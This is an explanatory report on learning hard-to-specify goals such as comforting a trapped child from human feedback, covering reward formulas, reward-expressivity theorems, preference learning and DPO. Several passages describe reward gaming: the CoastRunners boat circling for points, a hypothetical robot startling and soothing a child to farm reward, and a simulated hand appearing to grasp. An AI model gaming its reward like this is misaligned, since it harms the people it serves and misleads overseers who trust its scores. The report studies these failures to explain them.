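# Teaching machines goals that are hard to write down, such as acting human-like or comforting, through human feedback

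## What is an opaque objective?

An opaque objective is a goal that people can recognise when a machine meets it but cannot define precisely enough for the machine to compute. Examples include comforting a frightened person and moving like a human. Researchers usually train the system on people's judgements of its behaviour, because nobody has a formula for the goal.

Suppose a small rescue robot crawls through a gap in a collapsed building and reaches a trapped child. Human rescuers need another forty minutes to dig their way in. Until then, the robot must use its camera, speaker and lamp to keep the child calm.

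The robot has already finished one job, reaching the child. The rescuers had a map coordinate for the child, so a few lines of code can check whether the robot is within half a metre of it. Any two engineers who ran the code would get the same answer without watching the robot. Nobody can write similar code for "the child is calm and feels looked after", although a children's nurse watching the video feed could probably tell within a minute or two how things were going. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) similarly notes that users can easily define the objective for a game of Go or StarCraft but may struggle to do so for driving a car.

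### Basic terms

The robot, with its software, is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. At each step *t* it is in a state *s*, which includes its position and the condition of the child, and it takes an action *a*, such as rolling forward, dimming the lamp or speaking a sentence. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers.

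A *reward function* assigns a number, *r(s, a)*, to each action *a* the agent takes in a state *s*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to maximise the expected total of these numbers. In the usual notation, it maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ *r(sₜ, aₜ)*, where γ is a number slightly below one that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. For the journey through the rubble, the reward at each step could be minus the distance to the coordinate. The total is then highest for a robot that gets to the child quickly and stays there.

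An *explicit specification* is a statement of the desired behaviour, written in advance, that a computer can check. One example is "Be within half a metre of the coordinate inside ten minutes". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives another, which requires a home-care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of the smoke detector sounding. Checking such a specification gives a yes or a no, while a reward function gives a degree, but a machine must be able to calculate the result in both cases.

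The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which establishes whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned. The two nearly coincide for the map coordinate, but they can give opposite results for the child. An engineer might require the robot to keep its voice below 60 decibels, say something at least every twenty seconds and make no sudden movements. The robot could pass every check while the child beside it was terrified throughout.

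A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people really mean. The loudness of the child's crying would be an obvious one here, but it falls both when a child settles and when a child goes silent from shock. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, expect any reward function written by hand to be a rough proxy at best in realistic settings. Calinescu and colleagues use the word more approvingly, for a concrete stand-in that makes an abstract principle usable. A robot can't act on "respect autonomy" alone, but it can ask for the user's assent. The two senses are compatible, since a proxy can be indispensable and still be wrong in a particular case.

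### Names for the same difficulty

The literature has no settled term for such goals, so this report uses "opaque objective" for all of them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which reported the founding experiments in learning from people's comparisons, uses the phrase "hard to specify". Shah and colleagues also write of "fuzzy tasks". Their competition asked entrants to build agents for the video game Minecraft, and one of its four tasks was to create a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it. A program could presumably detect the water, but human raters had to judge whether the photograph was scenic. They watched videos of two agents and decided which had done the task better.

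Recent work on language models commonly uses the term "non-verifiable". Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, apply it to open-ended tasks, where no program can determine whether an answer is correct. The term is broader than "opaque objective". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts ethical deliberation among the non-verifiable tasks, and it is far from obvious that people recognise the right answer to an ethical question when they see one.

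Recognition is the part of the definition that needs the most care. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) divides fuzzy tasks by how well people judge them. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly what makes it a bus. On other tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether that did not exist. Calming a child seems to fall between these two cases. An onlooker can tell sobbing from quiet talk, but may well mistake a child who has merely stopped responding for a calm one. Calling comfort an opaque objective therefore implies that people can recognise it, and that could turn out to be false.

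People's judgements may also not reflect any definite objective. Much of the mathematics of learning from feedback assumes that people have a "true" reward function they cannot state, which training tries to estimate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that in many cases no such function may exist, especially where the only standard is subjective and possibly inconsistent preference, as with aesthetic criteria. If two parents disagree about whether a robot should distract a frightened child or talk openly about the danger, there may be no true reward for the robot to learn.

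### Opaque or merely laborious

Many goals are tedious to write out but not opaque. A full procedure for what the robot should do when it detects gas might have two hundred conditions, covering concentrations, ventilation, battery state and whom to notify, and take weeks to write. But a sensor or a clock can check each condition, and each week of work leaves fewer cases in which an expert would disagree with the procedure. With an opaque objective, some disagreement remains however long the list gets.

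Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including coding, mathematics, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgements in the course of other activities, such as accepting a paper, merging code or voting for a joke. The team trained three kinds of model to predict them. The first used only the results of programs run on each text. The second also used a language model's scores for each text on criteria stated in ordinary words. The third could learn from the text itself as well as the scores. Where the second model predicts better than the first, the stated criteria capture something the programs miss, and any further improvement from the third shows that the examples contain something the criteria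 leave out.

If the list of criteria was just too short, the goal would be laborious rather than opaque, so Spangher and colleagues estimated how much the missing criteria could improve prediction. They used capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not caught, based on how often a trapped animal is new. The team searched for criteria in rounds. If *G* is the improvement in prediction from the latest round, and μ is the chance that the next criterion proposed will be new, then the missing criteria would improve prediction by at most about *G* × μ/(1 − μ), plus an allowance for rare but valuable ones. In an invented example where the last round added 0.4 points and one proposal in five was new, the missing criteria would add at most about 0.4 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.1 points, before the allowance. The bound assumes that the searches find the more valuable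 criteria roughly first.

After this correction, a gap between words and examples remained in every field. Spangher and colleagues estimated that words could capture at least 85 percent of preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement.

These figures support the idea that opacity is real and comes in degrees, but they do not establish what the remainder consists of. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out rival explanations, but do not claim to have shown that it is unspoken human knowledge. Language models proposed the criteria, so the estimate excludes any consideration that would never occur to a model. The data are also all text, judged by readers at leisure. Nobody has a comparable number for comfort, though comfort is probably not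 entirely opaque, since part of it is not shining the lamp in the child's eyes, which a program can check.

### Forms of human feedback

If people can recognise good behaviour, they can pass that judgement on to a machine in several ways. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define most of the usual ones, which in the rubble would look like this:

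- **Demonstration:** a nurse steers the robot and speaks through it, and the robot's policy learns to imitate what the nurse did.
- **Rating:** an observer watches a recording of the robot with a child and gives it a number, say seven out of ten.
- **Comparison:** an observer watches two recordings and says which of them went better.
- **Correction:** an observer takes a stretch of imperfect behaviour and supplies an improved version, for instance by replacing a sentence that the robot spoke.
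- **Spoken comment:** an observer remarks on a kind of behaviour in ordinary language, such as "it keeps talking over the child".

A demonstration requires somebody who can produce the behaviour, and a nurse who is excellent at a bedside may be much less effective when speaking through a tracked robot's loudspeaker. A comparison requires only that the person recognise the better behaviour, so the 2017 experiments could include behaviour that people were unable to demonstrate. A comment can cover many situations at once, but somebody has to turn the words into a training signal.

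It is hard to say in general which form of feedback works best. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tried six forms in ten simulated environments, mostly walking and driving tasks, and judgements about whole classes of situation generally did better than the rest. But they generated all the feedback by computer from a reward function they already had. Although this is a sensible way to run a controlled test, it leaves out the difficulty of writing the goal down, which is what makes a goal opaque.

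### The same problem in the engineering of autonomous systems

Engineers who certify robots and vehicles face the same difficulty, because they need something to check a system against rather than something to train it on. In September 2021, a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems held a workshop on the question. The resulting roadmap, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), was written by fifteen of the programme's researchers from computing, aerospace engineering, psychology and sociology. It starts from the observation that every method of showing a system to be trustworthy, whether mathematical proof, testing or monitoring in operation, needs a specification first.

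Their discussion of disaster relief comes close to the case of the trapped child. They write that autonomous systems in an emergency need to meet social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements as well as functional ones. Designers should build these in from the start, and the requirements have to adapt to the situation, since emergencies are urgent and involve states of exception that are uncommon elsewhere. But the roadmap gives no example of an empathic requirement, and the open questions it lists for emergencies are about data security and collaboration between machines and people. Abeywickrama and colleagues also deliberately put off formalising any of their requirements until researchers better understand what trustworthiness demands.

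Abeywickrama and colleagues take their clearest examples from driving. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells a driver who is overtaking to return to the left at the earliest opportunity, but without cutting in. Learner drivers come to understand this through instruction and practice, but producing a machine-readable version remains an open problem. A driverless car at a crowded market square could wait until the way is entirely clear, which is safest, or creep forward as a human driver might. Social norms determine what creeping is acceptable, and the researchers note that some of these norms have no written standard. They ask whether someone will have to compile a codex of such norms before anyone can specify the behaviour.

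The roadmap's 45 references include none of the work on learning from people's comparisons, so the two lines of research seem to have arrived at the problem separately. They also respond to it in nearly the same way. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that in some applications, the task can be specified only by how well the system matches what people do. For example, a system that reads X-rays is, in effect, required to say what an expert radiologist would say.

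## Why can comfort and human-likeness not simply be written as a formula?

Before giving up on a formula, an engineer would reasonably try to write one. What follows is a constructed exercise with invented numbers, and nobody has proposed it for a real robot. Suppose the rescue robot can measure its own speed, its distance from the child, the loudness of its voice, the child's heart rate and whether the child is crying. A first attempt at a reward for comfort might be:

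*r* = −*w*₁ · max(0, *v* − 0.1) − *w*₂ · |*d* − 1| − *w*₃ · max(0, *L* − 60) + *w*₄ · max(0, *h′* − *h*) − *w*₅ · *c*

Here *v* is the robot's speed in metres per second, *d* its distance from the child in metres and *L* the loudness of its voice in decibels. The child's heart rate is *h* now and was *h′* one step earlier, and *c* is 1 while the child cries and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₅ are positive numbers that set how much each term counts. The robot loses reward when it hurries, leaves the one-metre mark or raises its voice, and when the child cries. It gains reward when the child's heart rate drops.

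Each term sounds sensible, and each has cases where the robot scores well and fails the child:

| Term | A case where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Slow approach | A child alone in the dark watches an unexplained light creep closer for five minutes |
| Fixed distance | The child reaches out to the robot, and it backs away |
| Soft voice | The child cannot hear the robot over the rescuers' drilling |
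| Falling heart rate | The child is losing consciousness |
| No crying | The child is too exhausted to cry, or is already unconscious |

The terms also fail when combined. A robot that sits silently a metre from an unconscious child receives no penalty, and may get a bonus as the child's heart slows. An engineer who noticed this could add a reward for the child answering when the robot speaks, but then the robot would be rewarded for repeatedly waking a child who had finally fallen asleep. To exempt sleeping children, the formula would have to distinguish sleep from unconsciousness. Each fix seems to need another judgement like those the nurse was making from the video.

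A formula for human-likeness has the same problem. A game character could earn full marks for walking at human speed, turning gradually and pausing now and then, even if it kept walking into the same wall.

### Collecting reward in circles

A less obvious flaw is that the heart-rate term rewards every fall in heart rate but does not penalize rises, so the robot could score very well by repeatedly startling and then soothing the child. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the same problem for a marathon runner whose only daily aim is to beat the previous day's time. The runner's best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again.

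Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported a very similar case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it, and had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

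DeepMind (2020) explains the case as reward shaping, in which designers reward an agent for steps along the way to make learning easier. Here the extra rewards changed which behaviour was best. As Abel and Ho recount, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping avoids this problem if the bonus is a difference of potentials. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is any score for how promising a state is. An agent that slips back then loses what it earned by improving. Over a long run the bonuses cancel to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

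This remedy works better for the boat race than for comforting the child. Since the bonuses cancel, they can speed up learning but cannot change which behaviour is best, so something else has to define the goal. In a boat race, the designers can reward crossing the finish line, but nothing in the comfort formula defines the goal in this way.

### People recognise more than they can state

A nurse can tell how a child is doing but probably could not write a formula for it. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people know things they cannot put into words. They ride bicycles without knowing how they keep their balance, and they recognize the mood in a face but can describe the signs only vaguely. He noted that British police assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the picture was only one clue among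 others.

Polanyi argued that people rely on details to attend to the whole. An observer who concentrates on the angle of a child's eyebrows loses sight of the child's mood. A nurse asked to list the signs of that mood would have to describe details that the nurse uses but does not normally focus on.

This shows that the nurse cannot write the formula, but not that nobody can. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts behind a skill. He also cited experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but picked out the wrong syllables when questioned, although the experimenters knew the right ones. He argued that a list of parts is still not a skill, because the learner must also discover how to combine them. His argument fits the five-term reward rather well, but it is weaker as a prediction about what research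 could eventually find. On that point, the gap that Spangher and colleagues measured between stated criteria and examples is better evidence, though only for text.

### The reaction belongs to somebody else

The map coordinate described the robot's own position, but comfort is a fact about the child, and human-likeness depends on how a movement looks to an observer. Yet *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* points out that a robot's reward has to be a function of its sensors. Conversely, a robot can measure things that people cannot see. The standard rewards for the paper's simulated robots penalized large motor torques, and the team removed this penalty because torques are invisible to a person watching.

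Abeywickrama and colleagues make the related point that trust requires a robot to be safe and people to see it as safe. They list inferring people's mental states, often from sparse sensor data, as an open problem for robots that work with people.

How much this matters depends on whose reaction counts. If the nurse's judgment counts, the robot's camera already records the necessary information, because the nurse is judging from its video. Only the rule for turning the pixels into a verdict is missing, which is again the problem of tacit knowledge. If the child's own feeling counts, the recording may not contain the information at all, for example when a child keeps quiet to be brave.

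Even then, a reward can exist. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and passes it the reward as an extra signal. But someone outside the agent then has to work out the reward.

### What counts changes with the person and the moment

A joke that helps a ten-year-old may upset a four-year-old, and a reassurance that works the first time may irritate by the fifth. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning assumes a given state and action always earn the same numerical reward, whereas people's preferences drift. Lambert also notes that the preferences of the people giving feedback depend on how a screen displays the options and can shift as they label many examples in a row.

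A designer can deal with much of this by putting more into the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that even when the relative importance of an animal's competing drives depends on context, the context can become part of the state. A robot whose state includes the child's age and everything anyone has said so far can have a fixed reward for the fifth reassurance.

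Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards on whole histories are reasonable to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Still, variation between children seems mostly to make the formula long rather than impossible. Drift in the raters' judgments is harder for a formula to account for, because a rater's fatigue is not part of the child's situation.

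### The terms conflict

Coming closer may comfort the child but also bring down dust, and talking may soothe the child but also drown out the rescuers' tapping. The formula has to weight these effects against each other, and nobody knows the right weights. Bowling and colleagues raise the same worry about a robot taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use.

A weighted sum may be the wrong kind of rule for combining aims such as safety and comfort, in which case estimating the weights from people's choices would not be enough. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a single reward on states and actions can reproduce a trade-off between several aims only if the trade-off is a weighted sum. Outside trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as never giving up any safety for the sake of comfort. Suppose safety has a weight of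 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1. Losing 0.001 units of safety then lowers the total by one, so gaining two units of comfort outweighs it. With a larger weight on safety, the same gain in comfort would outweigh only a smaller loss of safety, but it would still outweigh some loss.

Thresholds cause the same trouble. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that bodily needs have thresholds because physiological variables have lethal limits. An animal has to keep these variables within bounds rather than maximise them. A trapped child's need for air and warmth is presumably similar.

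Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard by requiring the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including mediocre ones. They require this because training in a complex environment often cannot find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

### Whether any reward exists

In a weak sense, a suitable reward does exist, even though nobody can write it for the reasons above. If a perfectly comforting robot chose its actions based only on its current state, we could give the real robot a reward of 1 whenever it does what the perfect one would do, and 0 otherwise. The perfect policy would then earn the highest possible total. Skalse and Abate note that some reward exists for any single policy that depends only on the current state, which makes the question of existence rather trivial. But this reward is useless, because its designer must already know what the perfect robot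 would do.

Most tasks allow several good behaviours. Abel and colleagues treated a task as a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether a reward assigned to individual states and actions could give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. They found that for some tasks, no such reward exists. One example is a grid in which the agent must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. Another has two states and two actions, and applies easily to the rubble example.

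Suppose the child alternates between restless and quiet spells whatever the robot does, starting with a restless one, and the robot can sing or talk in each. The task is to vary: sing in one kind of spell and talk in the other, either way round. Let the rewards for singing and talking be *p* and *q* in a restless spell, and *m* and *n* in a quiet one. Over one cycle the four possible policies earn:

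- sing, then talk (acceptable): *p* + γ*n*
- talk, then sing (acceptable): *q* + γ*m*
- sing both times (unacceptable): *p* + γ*m*
- talk both times (unacceptable): *q* + γ*n*

The two acceptable totals add up to *p* + *q* + γ(*m* + *n*), and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. The designer can fix this by having the state record the robot's last action, which makes it possible to reward a change. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later showed how a simple procedure for building such states resolves the example.

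It is less clear how common such tasks are. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found in nearly every setting that rewards could express only some of them. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Comfort may therefore be hard to express as a reward, since good nurses probably comfort patients in quite different ways, although the researchers warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. They also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a list of the acceptable policies, and nobody has such a list for comfort.

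These results bear on the *reward hypothesis*, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward number. Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true. They began with preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and proved that a reward on the latest experience can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

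- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one.
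- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience.

Without temporal γ-indifference, the other four conditions still guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. Under temporal γ-indifference, an earlier action can only multiply the difference in value between two options by a factor that is never negative, which can shrink the difference but cannot reverse it. The singing task violates this condition because talking is better if the robot has just sung, and singing is better if it has just talked.

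For comfort, completeness looks like the most doubtful condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose values are incomparable. A nurse may be unable to rank a calming lie against a frightening truth, which is different from finding them equally good. Training can hide this problem. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the team left those pairs out of the data.

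A reward with several components may express a goal that a single number cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, some such reward can capture it. Abel and Ho list other formats, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic. None of these helps a designer who cannot say which behaviour is better. Abel and Ho treat a reward as the form of a goal and the preference behind it as the goal's meaning. The theorems are about form, but comfort is hard to specify mostly because nobody has managed to state its meaning.

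### Are these goals only under-studied?

A sceptic could reply that nobody has tried hard enough, and there is something to this. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gave a simulated robot's backflip as a behaviour for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. Yet a footnote to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a reward that works, which took two hours to write:

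reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

The researchers called the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one their robot learned from about 900 human judgements. Two hours' work had produced a formula for the flip but not for its elegance. The evidence is thin, because the judgements came from the research team. Writing rewards also takes less work now that language models can draft the code, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues describe in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*.

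The sceptic would have a strong case if people wrote a formula for comfort in advance and it agreed with nurses about new children as often as nurses agree with one another. Steady progress would also support the sceptic, if each year of study reduced the remaining disagreement and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

Matching the nurses' judgments of recordings would not be enough to show that the comfort formula works. The score in CoastRunners was presumably a fair measure of how well people raced, but not of how well an agent raced after training on it. Testing the formula would require training a robot on it until the robot's score stopped rising, then checking whether the nurses still approved of what the robot did.

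## How is a goal learned from people's comparisons?

Nobody can write the formula for comfort, but a computer can try to estimate one from people's comparisons of recordings. After enough comparisons, it can fit a reward model, which is a function that predicts people's answers, and use it as the robot's reward.

Researchers worked on this idea for almost a decade before it succeeded on difficult tasks. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and scores its current action as good or bad. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), Gandhi, Oates and colleagues call TAMER one of the popular methods of its kind, though they taught their own simulated robot a backflip from one video and people's ratings of similarity. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues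 asked for comparisons between whole runs and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues asked for comparisons between short clips that same year, but a computer simulated the human answers.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined these ideas with deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Because they used short clips, they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort.

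### The training loop

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulated environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The computer cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recordings of the policy's behaviour. A rater picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two are impossible to compare.
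3. The computer adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

At the start, the policy acts at random and the reward model is untrained. If the rescue robot learned this way, the first pair of clips might show it bumping into a wall in one and spinning on the spot in the other. Much later, two clips might differ only in how long the robot waits after asking a question. Because raters always judge the policy's current behaviour, they can mark down new mistakes as they appear.

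The reward model saves labour, because reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience and nobody could score all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than one percent of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

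### Turning choices into numbers

A rater's answer says which clip is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every step. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let *R*₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and *R*₂ the same sum for clip 2. The model gives the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 as:

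*P*(1 over 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. To fit the reward model, the computer minimises a loss that measures how badly the predictions match the answers:

loss = −Σ [ *μ*₁ ln *P*(1 over 2) + *μ*₂ ln *P*(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater picked clip 1, *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0. If the rater picked clip 2, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are one half.

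Suppose the rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first clip with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73 percent. If the rater prefers the first clip, the comparison adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the rater prefers the second clip, it adds 1.31, and training then raises the second clip's reward and lowers the first one's.

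Only the difference between the sums matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether both clips were good or both were bad. A reward model for comfort could correctly rank two ways of frightening a child, but no one could tell from its scores that both were frightening.

The team also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make slips even when the right answer is obvious. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 50, or 71 percent. The change has little effect unless the clips are far apart. If the sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen, and one careless click adds 10 to the loss. With the allowance for random answers, the chance is about 5 percent and the click adds only 3, so it distorts the reward much less.

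### What the 2017 experiments found

The team first tried tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Raters took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons that a computer generated from the true reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this happened because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success.

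Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Human feedback beat the standard reward on the driving game Enduro, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, while the agent rarely passed one by chance. On Qbert, the agent never completed the first level. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the same work, says the method failed completely on Qbert and Breakout, but the paper reports substantial improvement on Breakout, at least with computer-generated comparisons. Each result with real raters comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

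These benchmarks are weak evidence about goals that are hard to write down, because the contractors who compared the clips were applying written instructions by eye. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. The experiments show that a system can recover a reward nearly intact from people's comparisons when someone has already written that reward down.

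New behaviours with no existing reward were the better test. The 900 comparisons for the backflip took less than an hour, and the hopping robot learned to land upright and flip again. With another 800, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, an agent in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and could judge the outcome only by their own impression of the videos. OpenAI also describes a failure, in which a simulated hand learned only to look as if it was grasping an object.

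### Which parts of the method mattered

The team then tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using computer-generated comparisons. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same shots.

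DeepMind explains that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model must predict rewards for situations no rater has judged. If it overestimates the reward for some strange behaviour, training steers the agent towards that behaviour. A reward model for comforting, trained only on a robot's clumsy first attempts, would presumably have a similar weakness. It might have learned that silence is better than shouting from data that included no robot staying silent for half an hour.

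Clips worked much better than single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, partly because raters needed a moment to understand even the shortest ones. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the games.

The team trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked raters about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The results were uneven, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

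### Goals that are spread over time

The reward model in these experiments scores each moment separately, or each group of four frames in the Atari games, and then adds up the scores. This fails when the value of an action depends on what came before, as with the fifth reassurance. It also poorly describes how raters judge, since someone who has just seen a robot drop a torch on a child will give little credit for the calm seconds that follow.

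*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward at each step depend on everything earlier in the clip, and adds a weight for each step that depends on the whole clip. The total for a clip becomes Σ *wₜrₜ*, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *wₜ* is its weight, and this total goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. The rewards and weights both come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, which is good at relating distant parts of a sequence.

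The clearest demonstration was a double backflip by the same hopping robot. The reward for this has to reflect how many times the robot has turned since it left the ground, so it can't depend on the present moment alone. With 300 comparisons of three-second clips, the robot learned to flip twice in each jump. A robot trained with a reward model based only on the present moment failed to learn this.

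The new model's advantage depended on the task. In mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal, the new model scored 49 on average, against 20 for the single-moment model and 59 for the true reward. On tasks with a robot arm, the scores were nearly equal, at 75 and 73. The weights also made sense to a human observer, peaking when the robot turned towards the goal or fell on its back.

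Kim and colleagues gave all the feedback themselves because they thought control tasks need expert raters. Their answers often differed from computer-generated ones based on the official reward. In one pair, the computer-generated answer favored the robot nearer the goal, although that robot was lying upside down. These differences cast some doubt on tests that rely on computer-generated comparisons, including the 2017 tests of the method's parts.

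The model's memory of 100 steps, or three seconds, is still very short for judging comfort, since a child's trust in a robot may grow or collapse over forty minutes. Longer clips would help, but a rater who takes four seconds to compare two hops would need over an hour to compare two complete rescues.

### Training without a separate reward model

Language models learn from comparisons too. A rater sees a prompt, such as a message from somebody who is frightened, and chooses between two replies. In the standard procedure, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to optimize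 the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their method, usually called DPO, relies on a known result about the penalised objective. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a reply, π_ref for the starting model and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for a reward *r* is then:

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

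The policy starts from the old probabilities and multiplies up the replies with high reward. *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is very expensive to calculate, since it involves every possible reply. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln [π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β ln *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term, β ln *Z*(*x*), which cancels, so the predicted preference depends only on the policy and the starting model. The computer can then train the policy directly on people's choices, using the same loss as before.

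Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the reply the rater chose and halved that of the other. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or 0.69, which gives a predicted 67 percent chance that the rater prefers the chosen reply. Before training, the chance was 50 percent because the policy and the starting model were identical. Each update is larger for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. When the researchers tried a simpler version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

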